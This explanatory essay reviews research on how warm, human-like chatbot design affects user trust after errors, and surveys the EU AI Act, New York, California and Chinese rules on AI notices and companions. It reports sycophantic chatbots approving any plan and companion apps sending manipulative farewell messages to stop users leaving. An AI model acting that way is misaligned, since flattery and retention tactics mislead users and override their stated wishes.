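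Even if a friendly manner protects trust, that may not be good for users. An error is the same evidence about a system's reliability whether the system calls the user "friend" or "master". If the servant's users lowered their trust by the right amount, the friend's users lowered theirs too little. But the servant's users may have overreacted, because a single loss on an uncertain investment is weak evidence of bad advice. The experiment can't show which is true, because Tobi's true skill was never defined.

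A loss in a game is also a failure of ability. Mou and colleagues summarise research on people suggesting that apologies usually help after such failures but can backfire when someone has been dishonest. Trust built on sycophancy may be more vulnerable to the kind of damage dishonesty causes. A user who discovers that a chatbot would have approved any plan learns that its latest answer was wrong and that its past approval was worthless. Cheng and colleagues measured trust right after the conversation, before users could learn from an unrepaired friendship that the advice had been bad.

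### Early errors, late errors and months of use

Errors might reduce trust more when they come early, because they form the user's first impression, or when they come late, because they are recent or the user has come to depend on the system. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ between people whose colour-identifying aid made most of its mistakes early and those whose aid made them late. That result may not apply to warm chatbots, because the aid was not a chatbot and had no warmth that might protect trust.

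The investment game shows what a second failure can look like. These are averages for both versions of Tobi:

| Round | Outcome | Coins entrusted | Trust rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Loss | 76.3 | 6.18 |
| 5 | Gain | 71.0 | 7.34 |
| 6 | Loss | 73.9 | 5.53 |
| 7 | Gain | 79.3 | 7.06 |

The rating started at 8.23, then fell by 2.05 points after the first loss and by 1.81 after the second. It ended lower after the second loss because it hadn't fully recovered from the first. This doesn't show whether early or late errors lower the rating more, since everyone had both losses in the same order. A proper test would give two groups the same errors in different orders.

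Investments did not follow the ratings. They fell by only about five coins after the first loss and rose by about five after the second, when ratings were at their lowest. Mou and colleagues think people were gambling their coins in the last round. If so, the final investments are a poor measure of trust, and a researcher who saw only those figures might conclude that the second loss had not reduced it.

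Evidence about weeks or months of use is scarce. According to Mou and colleagues, most studies measure trust only once, often at the end of a session. Seven rounds of a game or eight rounds of conversation can show how users first react to an error, but not whether they gradually learn that a warm chatbot is often wrong, or become so attached to it that they stop checking its answers. Kadambi and colleagues cite a longer study in which people who saw a chatbot as more human also reported greater changes in how they related to other people. This suggests that a chatbot's manner can have effects beyond the conversation, but it doesn't show what happens to trust after mistakes.

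Longer studies would also need to track the people who stop using the chatbot. If users who are let down leave and the others stay, average trust among the remaining users will rise even if nobody's trust has increased.

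## When does design for trust mislead, and what does the law say?

Design for trust misleads when it makes people trust a system more than it deserves, whether or not the designer intended this. Raising trust can still help people who would otherwise reject advice that is usually right. The law covers only a small part of the problem. For ordinary chatbots in the European Union, the main rule is that users must know they are dealing with an AI. Companies can largely choose the typeface, tone, layout and sources themselves.

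### The case for raising trust

People who ignore good advice do worse as a result, as did the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and the participants who ignored good advice when judging used cars. A design that persuaded them to trust the advice would have helped them, even if the design had nothing to do with the advice's quality.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people without an AI. Consulting the AI also made them more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

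*Humanizing Machines* argues that researchers have concentrated on the risks of human-like design and neglected its uses. Its examples include realistic training for students, more empathetic medical consultations whose advice patients follow more closely, and legal tools that non-experts can use. These systems may well be useful, but patients might follow advice because it is clear rather than because the system seems human. The paper says designers should match the strength of human-like cues to the system's competence, rather than make every system as human-like as possible.

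Whether higher acceptance does good depends on how often the advice is right and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a cue makes people accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. It does good on average if:

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice

Here p is how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the cue raises acceptance by 10 percentage points, people accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. The cue is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting a bad recipe is unlikely to do that much more harm than rejecting a good one, but accepting a wrong drug dose easily could.

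The value of p should be the AI's accuracy when the user disagrees with it, not its overall accuracy, because the cue matters mainly in those cases. In the earlier example of interfaces A and B, the AI was right on 80 of 100 questions. People working alone would have disagreed with it on 34 questions, and it was right on only 20 of those. The cue would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The case for raising trust is therefore strongest for users who know little about the subject, because they are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI.

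The argument also assumes that people trust AI too little. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions, people ignored some of the AI's good advice but also followed much of its bad advice. Raising their trust would have led them to follow more of both.

### A cue that gives no reason

Two banks could give their AI advisers the same friendly face, even though one adviser gives sound advice and the other gives poor advice. If the face makes customers at both banks equally more likely to accept the advice, it helps the first bank's customers and harms the second's. Because the face appears with both good and poor advice, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so it gives customers no reason to believe either adviser.

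The first bank's customers may have underrated its adviser, in which case the face brought their trust closer to what the adviser deserved. But a truthful record of the adviser's accuracy could have done the same, and the second bank would have gained much less by publishing its own. The objection is therefore strongest when a company could have offered evidence but used charm instead, and weaker when customers would not have read the evidence and would have ignored good advice.

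Some critics object even when the result is good. Freire and colleagues describe Marchegiani's argument that conversations with AI are likely to give people false beliefs about its human qualities. Marchegiani argues that these beliefs undermine people's autonomy, or control over their own choices, because people apply the rules of human relationships to a machine and end up acting in ways that don't reflect what they want.

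The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Many people rate chatbots as human-like, but they can do so without believing that a chatbot has feelings. The second premise fits some users of the companion app Replika, who described putting the chatbot's supposed needs before their own in online posts analysed by Laestadius and colleagues. The premise is harder to apply to someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit.

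A false belief that an AI has feelings also doesn't necessarily make its answers more convincing. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that whether people believe an AI depends more on how competent it seems than on how much it seems to feel.

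### Comfort, access and warranted cues

Many cues aren't claims about accuracy. Large type helps people with poor sight, a voice helps people who can't read a screen, and a polite greeting may make a nervous patient more comfortable. A designer who adds them for these reasons isn't deceiving anyone.

However, a cue can mislead users even when its designer means well. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, for example, a voice made people worse at judging answers. Removing the voice would be a poor remedy because some users need it. A designer could instead add a replay button and test whether it helps listeners notice more errors.

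Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, propose a standard for judging such choices. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- The company uses it truthfully, without meaning to deceive.
- It reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, such as its ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
- It leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

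To test the last condition, researchers can vary the model's quality and see whether users' trust changes with it. Because this takes a lot of resources, Liao and Sundar also suggest a shortcut. A cue is more likely to pass if users are able and motivated to examine it, or if it doesn't prompt an unreliable rule of thumb, such as that a system that explains itself must be capable.

The same cue can therefore be warranted for one user and not for another. Liao and Sundar imagine a symptom checker used by Eric, a patient with no expertise in medicine or AI, and Jessie, a primary-care doctor. An explanation of the diagnosis might help Jessie find a mistake but only reassure Eric.

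Liao and Sundar accept that some irrelevant cues are unavoidable because they serve other purposes. They suggest making these cues less prominent and showing the system's performance while users are forming their first impressions. They also suggest reminding users that a design comes from a template, but this seems less promising because the evidence that fixed notices work is weak.

The truthfulness condition is hard to enforce because a dishonest company can copy an honest one's cues. Liao and Sundar draw on research on animal and human signals, which holds that a signal is reliable if it is too difficult or expensive to send for those who lack the quality it indicates. They recommend cues that take a company time or money to produce, such as audits, certification and thorough documentation.

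A cue isn't informative just because it is expensive. Liao and Sundar note that a user-friendly explanation costs more to produce than an accuracy figure but may reveal less about how often the system is wrong. Whatever its price, an audit is useful if a poor system would probably fail it. Liao and Sundar also acknowledge that expensive cues could put small companies at a disadvantage.

### Commercial pressure

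Kereopa-Yorke argues that commercial pressure leads companies to put building trust ahead of setting accurate expectations, and identifies four sources of vulnerability in AI interfaces: simulated thought, cues that raise or lower the system's apparent authority, control of users' attention, and conflicts between selling a product and keeping its users safe. Examples include shrinking disclaimers and the "Think" button, which turns the appearance of deliberation into a selling point.

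Both examples have more innocent explanations. A "Think" button often starts a slower mode that can give more accurate answers, so the label may be partly informative. Companies may have shortened disclaimers because users ignored them. Kereopa-Yorke attributes manipulative patterns to the conditions of commercial development rather than to malice. If so, a team could produce a misleading interface without anyone intending to.

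Two experiments that Kereopa-Yorke cites give more direct evidence of how appearances can mislead. In one by Bhat, 103 people used an AI whose answers appeared either gradually, as if being typed, or all at once. The typing effect made the AI seem more competent, warm and trustworthy, but not more effective. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, radiologists preferred an interface that combined text with confidence scores and heatmaps, but they were more accurate with a text-only one.

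De Freitas and colleagues, as reported by Freire and colleagues, found that some companion apps sent manipulative farewell messages to keep people talking after they had said they wanted to leave. Another app, Flourish, did not, so such messages are a design choice. They are harder to defend than a friendly face because they work against what the user has just asked for.

### Three positions on design

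Few researchers openly argue for maximising acceptance, but a company that chooses designs by satisfaction or time spent will tend to maximise it. This can be reasonable for a film recommender, because mistakes do little harm and users soon discover them. It is much harder to justify for a medical chatbot, or for a shopping assistant whose owner earns more from some products than others.

Removing human-like cues would protect some users, but it would not fix the main problem. Names and pronouns often have little effect on trust, and sycophancy can influence people even when the AI's style is not human-like.

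Freire and colleagues list 21 risks of treating AI as human, including unearned trust, emotional dependence, lost skills and confusion about who is responsible for harm. They advise avoiding cues that imply more than the system needs to do its job, especially in medicine, education, therapy and companionship. They don't recommend removing every human-like feature, because some make systems easier to use.

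They also describe three proposals by Birch for making it more obvious that a chatbot is artificial. Users could receive a short introduction to how it works, adjust its personality, or see it occasionally break character. These remedies need testing, because understanding the technology doesn't always weaken people's social response to it. In one study, students felt closer to the voice assistant Alexa and thought it more intelligent after week-long programming workshops. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed varied human-like framing directly, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

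Calibrated trust is the best of the three aims for factual answers because it allows designers to raise trust when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. It is hard to achieve because a company has to know when its system is likely to be wrong and how users respond. It is also not enough to guide the design of AI companions. A lonely user could judge exactly how reliable a companion's facts are and still stay up all night because the companion seemed sad to see her go. Designers therefore need a separate reason for using cues that create attachment, even if those cues don't affect what users believe.

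### The rules in December 2026

The table covers three especially relevant articles of the EU's AI Act, as well as laws in two American states and China. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

| Rule | What it reaches | What it leaves alone | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
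| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion, such as a friendly tone | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Interfaces through which people oversee high-risk systems | Most general chatbots and search tools | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Whether users know they are dealing with an AI | Accuracy, sources and most choices of layout and tone | 2 August 2026 |
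| New York law | Notices from AI companions | Other chatbots | In force |
| California law | Notices from companion chatbots that people could mistake for humans | Other chatbots | In force |
| China's interim measures | Human-like services with ongoing emotional interaction | Customer service, for example | 15 July 2026 |

Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

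A medical app might meet these conditions if it persuaded patients to stop treatment by inventing accuracy figures. A reassuring typeface would not meet them. A farewell message that kept someone talking for ten more minutes probably wouldn't either, because the harm would be too small.

Article 14 deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates. Companies will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The later date in the table applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

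The insurance clerk's tool would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims for car accidents or floods. Even where the article applies, awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since an overseer can know about the bias and still miss a wrong answer. Planting errors to see whether overseers catch them would be a better test of the interface than checking that it displays a reminder.

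Article 50(1) already applies to chatbots. The July amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to content from older AI systems, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this delay does not cover chatbot notices. Users can't see machine-readable marks without a tool, so the marks have little direct effect on trust.

The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines on Article 50 that the chatbot notice is meant to prevent overreliance and let people calibrate their trust. A prominent message such as "You are interacting with an AI system" will usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" won't be. Companion chatbots and those that give health or financial advice are likely to need periodic reminders.

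A company doesn't have to tell users they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious, but a human profile picture or a realistic voice makes that harder to argue. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines take effect only when the Commission formally adopts them in all EU languages. The legal duty to give notice does not depend on their adoption.

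The notice can correct someone who thinks a person is writing, but like any fixed notice, it does little else to help users judge how much to trust the AI. Most ChatGPT users already know they are using an AI. The guidelines' additional requirement that AI agents disclose whom they are acting for is more useful. If the shopping assistant "David" can place orders, the shopper should learn that it acts for the store, but the requirement doesn't extend to disclosing which products earn the store most.

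The American rules also rely on notices. According to Freire and colleagues, New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours during continued use. California requires a clear notice when a companion chatbot could mislead someone into thinking it is human, with repeated notices for minors. These notices address the false belief that a companion is human, but people may still become attached to one they know is artificial.

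China's rules cover more of the relationship between user and AI. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued the rules in April. They apply to public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction.

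China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services require safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Services also may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). The rules would not cover a bank's customer-service chatbot, even if it had a human name and face.

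Most of the designs that influenced people's judgement in experiments therefore remain legal unless they cause serious harm. These include fluent explanations of wrong answers, links that don't support the text, and agreement with whatever the user believes. General consumer law may still cover a false claim, such as an invented accuracy figure. Banning every uninformative cue would be unworkable, since the ban would extend to typefaces and greetings. A narrower rule could require companies to test medical and financial chatbots with planted errors before release, but none of the six rules in the table requires such a test for ordinary chatbots.
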